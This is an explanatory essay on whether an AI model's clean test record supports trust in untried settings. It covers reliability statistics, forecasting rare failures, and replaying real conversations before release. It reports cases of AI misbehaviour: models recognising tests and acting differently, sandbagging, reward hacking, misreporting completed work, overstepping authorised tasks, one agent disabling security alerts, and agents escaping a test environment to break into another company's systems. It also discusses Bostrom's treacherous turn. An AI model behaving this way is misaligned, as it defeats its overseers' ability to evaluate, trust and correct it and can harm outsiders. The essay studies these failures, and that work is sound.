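The observer is right to become more confident, since the record has almost ruled out general carelessness. But the chance that the model behaves well only in conditions like the tests has doubled, because that hypothesis also predicted a clean record. The odds between the top two rows are 9 to 1 in every column, and only a trial for which those two hypotheses predict different results could change them.

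The answer therefore depends heavily on where the 9 to 1 odds came from. They could come from experience with earlier systems. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a method of developing software that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. Someone who started with no opinion about the method should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If eight earlier models had all behaved as well in use as in testing, the chance for the ninth would be 9/10, or odds of 9 to 1.

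Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new product is like the old ones, and software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are. A new language model often differs from its predecessor in size, training and abilities, so eight good predecessors may be weaker evidence than eight similar products would be.

An observer who claims to know nothing still has to choose starting odds. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice when nobody has seen a failure. After ten trials without a failure, two standard ways of representing ignorance give expected failure rates of 8.3% and 4.5%. Winkler and his colleagues recommend using all available background information, and argue that it is "better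 to be candid than conservative". In a setting with no trials, only background information can support an estimate.

A very long clean record can even reduce confidence in a system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that when assessors aren't sure their tests are independent, a cautious calculation of their confidence can rise with more failure-free tests, peak and then fall towards zero.

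A long run of clean trials can lower confidence in a system. Suppose an assessor is 98% sure that a system fails once in 10,000 trials, which is good enough. She gives a 1% chance that it fails once in 100, and a 1% chance that it fails too often in use but passes every test because the tests are so alike. After 500 clean trials, she should be about 98.9% sure that the system is good enough. After 10,000 she should be 97.3% sure, and after 50,000 only 40%. Even a good system would probably have failed at least once in 50,000 trials, so a clean record that long makes it more likely that the tests were too alike to expose failures.

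### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Some failures do so much harm that even a very low rate is unacceptable, and testing may be unable to show that the rate is low enough, even if the setting never changes. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that if a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so engineers would need to have seen a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more.

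Background knowledge can make up for limited testing, but it has to supply nearly all the grounds for confidence. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, each hour of testing without a failure adds one hour to the time the system has an even chance of surviving. Engineers who want that time to be a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, have to start out believing that it is already 999,000.

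Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on this argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged its basic message still valid. Much cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to worry more about whether the simulation was accurate and whether the software that checked the results could be trusted. They also wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the other evidence about it, although their earlier paper was commonly misread as setting a fixed limit.

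Language models have this problem because so many people use them. The shop's bound of 0.1% would still allow a million failures in a billion requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions every day. The paper proposes a way to forecast failures that haven't yet appeared.

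Jones and colleagues estimate each test query's chance of producing a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether the model passed. Two queries can both produce harmless answers even though one had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one and the other had a one-in-fifty chance. They use the ten riskiest queries to estimate how quickly the highest risk grows as the number of queries increases.

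Let Q(n) be the level of risk that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues find that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, testers measure the first two values and calculate the others:

| Number of queries (n) | Risk of the riskiest query, Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
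| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Ignoring its sign, the logarithm falls by a third between the first two rows, from 6 to 4, so it should fall by another third in each later row, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. A developer who saw only harmless answers to 1,000 queries would have reason to expect harmful ones at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on several Claude models, mainly using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. Some misses were much larger, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk, which can falsely reassure developers, 34% of the time,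 compared with 72% for a simpler statistical forecast.

The researchers also tried to forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power, when a model received different instructions about its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.14 on questions where none of the tested instructions had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is where a forecast was most needed. These were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when nobody gives it a list of options.

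Rare failures can also add up when no single query is especially risky. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 39%. Looking for the worst query wouldn't reveal this combined risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast it as well.

These forecasts all assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues hope that future queries will often resemble past ones, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. The shop could use the method to estimate what will happen when it has a hundred times as many customers at home, but not what will happen with its first customer abroad, unless it had reason to think that customers there send the same sort of requests.

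### When extrapolation works

People often extrapolate successfully, but they usually rely on more than a record. A chemist expects the next emerald to be green because traces of chromium or vanadium give emeralds their colour, and that doesn't depend on the date. Engineers expect a bridge that has carried a 40-tonne lorry to carry a 20-tonne one because they know a lighter load puts less stress on it. In both examples, they understand the cause, so they can tell which differences between the old and new cases matter.

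The shop can add this kind of knowledge to its calculation. Suppose its engineers have good reason to believe that the model fails on new requests at most k times as often as on familiar ones. With 2% of requests new, the overall bound becomes (0.98 + 0.02k) × 3/n. For 3,000 clean trials, that is about 0.12% if k = 10 and about 0.3% if k = 100, compared with 2.1% without that knowledge. More trials on familiar requests also become useful again. With k = 10, 30,000 clean trials lower the bound to about 0.012%.

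It is hard to justify a value for k. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can often build a machine to withstand more stress than it will meet, and then trust it under ordinary conditions. That works when behaviour changes smoothly with some measurable stress, but software's behaviour often doesn't. A program can handle orders for 20 and 40 items but crash at 30 because of a programming mistake that affects only that number. In 1993 they also wrote that engineers didn't know how to describe the stress of a program's environment well enough to compare environments.

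Pan and colleagues argue that a statement about an AI system's reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure and an "operational envelope", which specifies the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools, and how far conditions may drift or become hostile. Evidence remains valid only while those conditions are materially unchanged. But a company can't decide whether a change is material without knowing what causes the system to succeed or fail.

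A good record can be strong evidence about some parts of a task in a new setting and weak evidence about others. If a shop's model uses a calculator to work out refunds, its record at home is good evidence that it will add them up correctly abroad, because the same calculator will do the arithmetic. Its record is weaker evidence that it will correctly tell customers abroad whether they are entitled to a refund. Its answers at home depended on what it had learned about that country's consumer law, and it may have learned much less about the law abroad. The shop could have a million correct answers about the law at home and still not know how often the model will be wrong about the law abroad.

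## Does behaviour in tests carry over to real use?

Before every release, the developer of a language model has test results and wants to know how the model will behave in millions of conversations and jobs that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, acknowledges that nobody can try a model in every possible environment, so the company has to rely on tests and on observations in narrower settings.

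Jobs in real use are often longer and messier than those in the tests, and the model often has more tools and wider access. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

### Longer jobs and wider access

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, independently of the other steps. A 20-step test will contain a harmful action about 2% of the time, and a 1,000-step job about 63% of the time. A tester who ran the short test 30 times would have a 55% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

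OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused access. Testers can also miss a problem if they judge one action at a time, because a series of permissible steps can lead to something nobody authorised.

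OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen. As the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI concludes that tests should match the length and mix of real tasks. This is a company's account of its own model, but it is some evidence that results carry over when tests resemble real use.

A model can't misuse something it can't access, so a test that gives it less access than it has in real use can miss failures. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. In a test with the same instruction but no alerts to disable, the agent would have appeared to comply.

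### Can models tell a test from real use?

In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested whether nine leading AI models could tell tests from real use, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The models judged 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, split evenly between tests and real use, and between chats and agents' work. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

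Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83 overall at telling tests from real use, and 0.95 on agents' work. The best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on chats. Two human reviewers scored higher, with 0.81 on chats and 0.996 on agents' work. The models also labelled too many interactions as tests, so they would have mistaken some real users for testers.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised tests much more often. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with several kinds of test, including tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) and for cheating to get a good score. One copy of the model produced each transcript, and a separate copy judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the first copy's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about tests.

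| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it a test when asked | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning considers how it is being judged | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The first row shows what the model can work out when asked. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, that doesn't show whether the model recognised the test while doing the task. The other two rows come closer to showing that, but they miss any recognition the model didn't write down.

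Most of the clues were ordinary, such as the exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name that GPT-5.2 noticed. Better formatting would remove clues like these, but the task itself can also be a clue. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet. A model given such a job has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the details are.

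Models also now mention tests more often without being asked. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported rates of 1% to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

The latest system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give similar evidence. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's figures for its own models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews transcripts of simulated audits, and a judge scores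 each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected one of its choices. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. The complaint is fair, because a choice that awareness has shaped could be more careful, more evasive or just different.

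### When recognising a test changes behaviour

Testers can't tell how far to trust their result just from how often a model recognises its tests. Suppose a model recognises half of them. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time otherwise, testers will see a rate of 3%, but users will see 5%. If it misbehaves 3% of the time either way, testers and users will both see 3%.

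Needham and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise tests, as did Williams and colleagues when they asked GPT-5.2 to spot them. To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation. Hobbhahn reports that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, and fewer when researchers added such thoughts. Abdelnabi and Salem instead changed models' awareness of being tested by altering their internal activity. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the effect on safety varied between models in size and direction.

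One recent model cheated much less when told that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an artificial environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

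peralice calls these results very tentative, since they come from a few days' work on one environment. They still matter for how we interpret Fable 5.2's good record elsewhere. Across peralice's whole set of tempting environments, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Its low average may mostly reflect how well it recognises traps.

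In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared whether six OpenAI models respected warnings during long test tasks and in similar decisions in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually worry that models will behave better in tests than in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the tests and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

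A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick.

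These figures alone could mean that models guess badly in cases that are hard anyway. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially raised their success rate and naming the wrong one lowered it. The tests matched real cases only approximately, so the size of the gaps is less certain than the effect of naming the objective.

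The test poorly predicted how often a model would respect warnings in real use, but OpenAI reports that models with higher test scores also tended to do better in real use. A company could use such a test to choose between two models, even though it couldn't rely on either score as a forecast.

Training can also make a model behave worse when it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated in dozens of ways on graded tasks, but it was no worse than regular Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was plainly visible.

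Hacker Opus's behaviour follows an if-then pattern like those Mischel and Shoda described in people, unlike emergent misalignment, which spreads to unrelated subjects. An obviously graded test would make Hacker Opus look worse than it is in ordinary conversation, and a test with no sign of grading would make it look better than it is in graded work.

Being watched is different from being tested, because someone can also monitor real work. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. The models chose between two answers after a cue that someone might monitor them or a cue that nobody would. The share of answers that followed the rule differed between the two cues by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The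 wording of the rules varied from value to value, so it's hard to say how much of the difference between values came from the values themselves.

A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might also deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that a model might do this either to improve its chances of release or because it was reluctant to behave dishonestly. thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of sandbagging in biology tests, where it did no better than its predecessor in several areas. But one outside evaluator found large improvements in biology and another found mixed results, so the suspicion is only a guess.

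### Forecasting behaviour before release

The most direct way to find out whether test results carry over is to forecast a model's rate of misbehaviour, release the model and measure the rate. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI. To make the forecast, they took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After release, they applied the same checks to the new model's real conversations.

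The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the measured rates, although they had updated the method after the release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

They first checked whether a forecast got the direction of a change right. Replayed conversations predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, got seven right, about as many as guessing would. For changes that large across all kinds of misbehaviour, replay was right 84% of the time. But nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so a developer can't expect this accuracy from every forecast.

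Replay did less well against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Replay was more accurate in 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average error was no smaller. The simple forecast was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. Of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was more accurate in eight.

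The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of it to differences between the replay software and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

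The same automatic graders labelled the replies before and after release, so the comparison is fair but can't reveal the graders' mistakes. If the graders missed half of all deceptive replies both times, the forecast and the measurement could match exactly even though both were half the true rate.

Replay greatly reduces the problem of models recognising tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 called 5.12% of replayed conversations tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. Replay also covers requests that a test writer might never think of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only across the full range of real use. Calculator hacking was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automatic audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release.

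Replay is harder when the model can act. Researchers can't let an unreleased model change live files or send real messages, because it might cause the damage they are trying to predict. Instead, they can have another model simulate the results of its actions. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. At first, a model comparing a real session with a simulated one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original code, past tool results and read-only access to some services.

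OpenAI has since added forecasts of this kind to its safety reports, including a section in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on forecasting misaligned behaviour in internal Codex use. But in December 2026 the company warned that newer models may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool results. A simulation that current models take for real use may therefore not convince later ones.

Outside researchers can use the method only with weaker data, because companies generally can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. That is useful for a rough comparison, but the errors are too frequent to settle whether a model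 is safe.

Williams and colleagues also warn that their results don't show that forecasts will hold when a model gains substantially new tools or access. If users never had a tool, there are no past conversations with it to replay. Replays are also likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

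### The incidents of 2026

In several cases in 2026, AI agents under test went beyond what people had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* recounts the most serious case, in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of the test environment and broke into another company's systems. Business Standard reports that the models had become focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it.

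People outside the company suffered real effects, so what a model does in a test doesn't always stay there. The incident also shows that these agents could exceed their limits when pursuing a difficult goal. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, such as helping a customer with a spreadsheet, because the pressure to solve a hacking challenge may have caused the agents to exceed their limits. To estimate how often they would do so elsewhere, someone would have to vary the task and keep the limits the same.

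In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends notes that it had also become better at finishing difficult work. The persistence that helps an agent overcome obstacles may also lead it to exceed its limits, so we can't assume that a more capable model will stay within them more reliably.

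OpenAI considered these results good enough evidence to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will learn how often the model would have misbehaved with the public. This affects any attempt to judge tests by comparing them with real use. If companies release only models that pass, they will rarely discover that a bad result was misleading, though they can discover this about a good one.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to thezvi, the company found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The way GPT-6.1 reported its work to users was one of the problems that had held it back, so similar overall scores could easily hide the result that matters most to someone relying on those reports.

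Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. This precaution is sensible, but it creates another difference between training and use. If a model couldn't reach outside websites during training, its behaviour there is weak evidence of what it will do when a customer connects it to the internet.

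### If the system is behaving strategically

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general reason to distrust a good record in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system whose aims its developers would reject might be clever enough to understand its own situation. While it is weak, they can retrain it or shut it down, so cooperating serves its aims best. It stops cooperating only when it is strong enough that nobody can prevent it from achieving those aims. Bostrom called this change a treacherous turn. A system with good aims would also cooperate while it was weak, so, as with the model that behaves well only in test-like conditions, a good record doesn't change the odds of which kind of system it is.

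Bostrom thought experience with earlier systems could mislead people about later ones. If weak systems cause accidents through incompetence, stronger ones will cause fewer, and people will reasonably conclude that greater ability makes AI safer. That conclusion could be right for years and then fail when a system becomes able to plan around its developers.

His argument applies even if the system can't recognise tests, because a strategic system would behave well with real customers too, as long as people could still notice and correct misbehaviour. Years of satisfactory use would then have the same weakness as a test record.

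One reply is that a strategic system would sometimes mistake a test for real use. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests, with independent errors, and misbehaves in the rest. Its chance of a clean record over 300 tests is only about 5%, so passing them all would be good evidence against this kind of strategy. But if it recognises 99.99% of them, as GPT-5.2 did with tests for scheming when asked, its chance of a clean record is 97%.

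Replayed conversations strengthen this reply, because a system that can't distinguish them from real use can't behave well only in tests. But Bostrom's system would behave well in ordinary conversations too, because it has nothing to gain by misbehaving in them. A replay without misbehaviour is therefore evidence that a system doesn't misbehave whenever it thinks nobody is testing it, but hardly any evidence that it isn't waiting for a rare and valuable opportunity.

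Another reply is that today's models don't seem capable of keeping up such a pretence. Agents often fail at tasks they have completed before, and a few instructions about a role can change how a model behaves. The six models Hsu and Arnesen studied also respected warnings less in tests than in use, whereas a system trying to win its developers' approval should do the opposite. Fable 5.2's behaviour looks more strategic, but the model may have taken the added line as a hint about what the user cared about.

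This is a good reason to doubt that current models are carrying out a long-term plan, but it applies only to their present abilities. Developers want models that pursue long tasks more consistently, and a model that improved at this would also be better at keeping up a pretence if it had a reason to. Hsu and Arnesen's result also covers only warnings, so a model could do badly there and still behave strategically where more was at stake.

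Critics can also object that, by Bostrom's argument, no system could earn trust by behaving well, however good its aims. A defender can answer that the argument applies only to telling good aims from bad ones that a system is waiting to act on, and that bad behaviour is still informative. Someone with strong independent grounds for thinking such patient bad aims very unlikely could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still trust the system.

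## What evidence would justify trust in a setting not yet tried?

To learn much about customers abroad, the online shop needs results from varied situations, predictions that could have turned out wrong, and some knowledge of why the model succeeds or fails. More answers from customers at home would add little. The shop can also limit what the model can do, so that there is less to predict.

### Sampling situations

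A model's average score is a poor guide to how it will perform in a new situation if models that do well in one situation do badly in another. Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests, provides a way to measure the size of this problem. It splits the variation in scores into differences between models, differences between situations, and the interaction between the two, which is how much a model's performance relative to other models depends on the situation.

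Suppose the shop tests three models on three kinds of request, with so many requests of each kind that chance hardly affects the results. The table shows the percentage each model handles correctly:

| | Refunds | Deliveries | Complaints | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 70 | 72 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 82 | 54 | 72 |
| Model C | 62 | 64 | 66 | 64 |
| Average | 80 | 72 | 64 | 72 |

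Model A's average score is eight points above the overall average, and so is the average score on refunds. Without an interaction, A would score 88 on refunds. It scores 98, so the interaction adds ten points. The same calculation for all nine scores gives three interactions of +10, three of −10 and three of 0.

We estimate the variance of the interaction by squaring these nine values, adding them to get 600, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1), which gives 150. The variance of the three model averages is 64, but the interaction accounts for 150/3, or 50, because each average covers only three kinds of request. That leaves 14 for lasting differences between the models. By the same method, the variance for differences between situations is also 14.

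The generalisability coefficient, G, is the share of the variation in the models' averages that comes from lasting differences between them. Here it is 14/(14 + 150/n), where n is the number of situations in each average. The last column shows what G would be if the interaction variance were only 5:

| Situations averaged | G, interaction variance 150 | G, interaction variance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
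| 3 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 43 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The shop would need about 43 kinds of request to rank these models with much confidence. Repeating the same three kinds thousands of times would leave G at 0.22, because only adding new kinds reduces the interaction's effect on the average.

Even a perfectly measured average may not help predict performance in the next situation. Suppose A is eight points better than B on average over all possible situations. If the interaction variance is 150 and the variation is normally distributed, A would still do worse than B in about a third of new situations.

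G is useful for choosing between models, but the shop may need to know whether a model is good enough to use at all. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports a second coefficient, Φ, that the shop can use for this. Φ also counts how much the situations differ in difficulty, since a model can look good because its tests were easy. In the shop's example, Φ is 14/(14 + (14 + 150)/3), or 0.20.

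Real safety tests can have large interactions too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work into steps. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, so a tester might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

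But that figure describes the scaffolds' average effect across models. One scaffold split each task between several copies of the model and combined their answers. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that knew only the average effect could have unexpectedly made either model's results worse.

Gringras estimated that a single combined safety score had a G of 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The data therefore can't show whether such a score is nearly useless or very good. The interval is so wide largely because four benchmarks and six models are small samples of situations and models, even though the study scored more than 60,000 answers.

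The way testers ask a question can also be part of the interaction. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) divides the variation that depends on the measuring method by that variation plus the model's own variation. A ratio near 1 means the result describes a pairing of a model with a method rather than the model alone. The comparable ratio for the shop's models and situations is 150/(150 + 14), or 0.91.

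The calculation extends to new situations only if the tested ones represent them. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by treating its essay tasks and raters as samples from larger collections. If the shop samples only requests from its home country, its G applies only to other requests from that country. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot across the factors that will vary in use, which for the shop would include the customer's country, language and kind of problem.

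### Predictions made in advance

A model's supporters learn more from how it does abroad if they write down beforehand how often they expect it to fail, and on which requests. Otherwise they can easily explain any result afterwards, blaming a bad one on unusual customers or saying a good one shows the model was reliable all along.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should prioritize such predictions over performance. Its main example, which resembles the earlier comparison of assistants A and B, involves six self-driving systems that perform equally well on average. Some have trouble mainly on winding roads or in fog, which passengers can avoid, while two fail in patterns that are hard to find. A second program can learn to make these predictions from the system's past results, even if it can't drive.

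Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built predictors of this kind for 15 language models. They used a model to rate more than 16,000 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science each question demands. Most scales run from 0 to 5 or above. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a question demands level 4 on a scale and the model's ability is only level 2, it will probably fail, and the shortfall in that ability is a likely reason.

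For each model, they trained a predictor on these ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a language model that they trained further for the purpose, and the other used averages of numerical codes for the words. The table shows each one's discrimination, where 0.5 is again no better than chance:

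| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The trained language model did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks, and the word codes were close behind. On new benchmarks, though, the word codes did slightly worse than chance. Testing only on familiar tasks would have missed most of this difference, so a predictor also needs testing outside the settings used to build it.

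A score of 0.75 is good enough for deciding which answers to check first, but not for leaving an important answer unchecked. The demand-based predictor's probabilities were more reliable, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks, compared with four and twelve for the trained language model.

Predictions worsened more for reasoning models. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that their 20 benchmarks covered too few combinations of demands and had too few questions hard enough for the best models. All 15 models are now old, and the shortage of hard questions would be a bigger problem with current ones.

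Microsoft's article on this research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. That seems to overstate the preprint's result, where 0.88 measures how well the predictions separate GPT-4o's successes from its failures on familiar tasks, not the percentage of predictions that were right.

The choice of score can make a predictor look better than it is. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. They found that a predictor that rated every task as equally hard still scored 0.715 for separating successes from failures, because it accounted for differences in strength between agents. A predictor whose only information about the tasks was each benchmark's average difficulty scored 0.806.

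One study measured how well a predictor ranked tasks by difficulty within a benchmark. The correlation with the actual ranking was 0.399 when the predictor had seen other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when the benchmark was new. It is therefore possible to predict which tasks an agent will find hard in an unfamiliar setting, but not yet reliably.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) separately tests whether a method can predict new attempts at known tasks, new tasks in a known benchmark, and results on a new benchmark. The shop's move abroad is most like the last. If a seller offers the shop a prediction method, the shop should ask which of these tests the method passed and whether it beat a simple forecast such as "the failure rate will stay the same".

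Failed predictions are useful too. Krsteski and Meyer suggest investigating tasks that turn out much easier or harder than expected. A surprisingly easy task may have appeared in the model's training, and a surprisingly hard one may be impossible because of a fault in the test. A similar investigation could show the shop that its model fails abroad because a delivery database is missing, which the shop can fix without changing the model.

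### Knowing why it works

If the shop knew what made its model answer correctly, it could ask whether the same cause would apply abroad. Philosophers disagree about how much people must know about the inner workings of an AI system before relying on it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) compares the demand for transparency with computational reliabilism, an alternative that Durán helped develop.

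Advocates of transparency want to see how a system produces its output. One method measures how much each input influences a decision. Durán and Pozzi describe a program that classified a man as having a low income despite his large capital gains. The analysis showed that his marital status, relationship and education mattered most, not his country of origin, which someone might have suspected was responsible.

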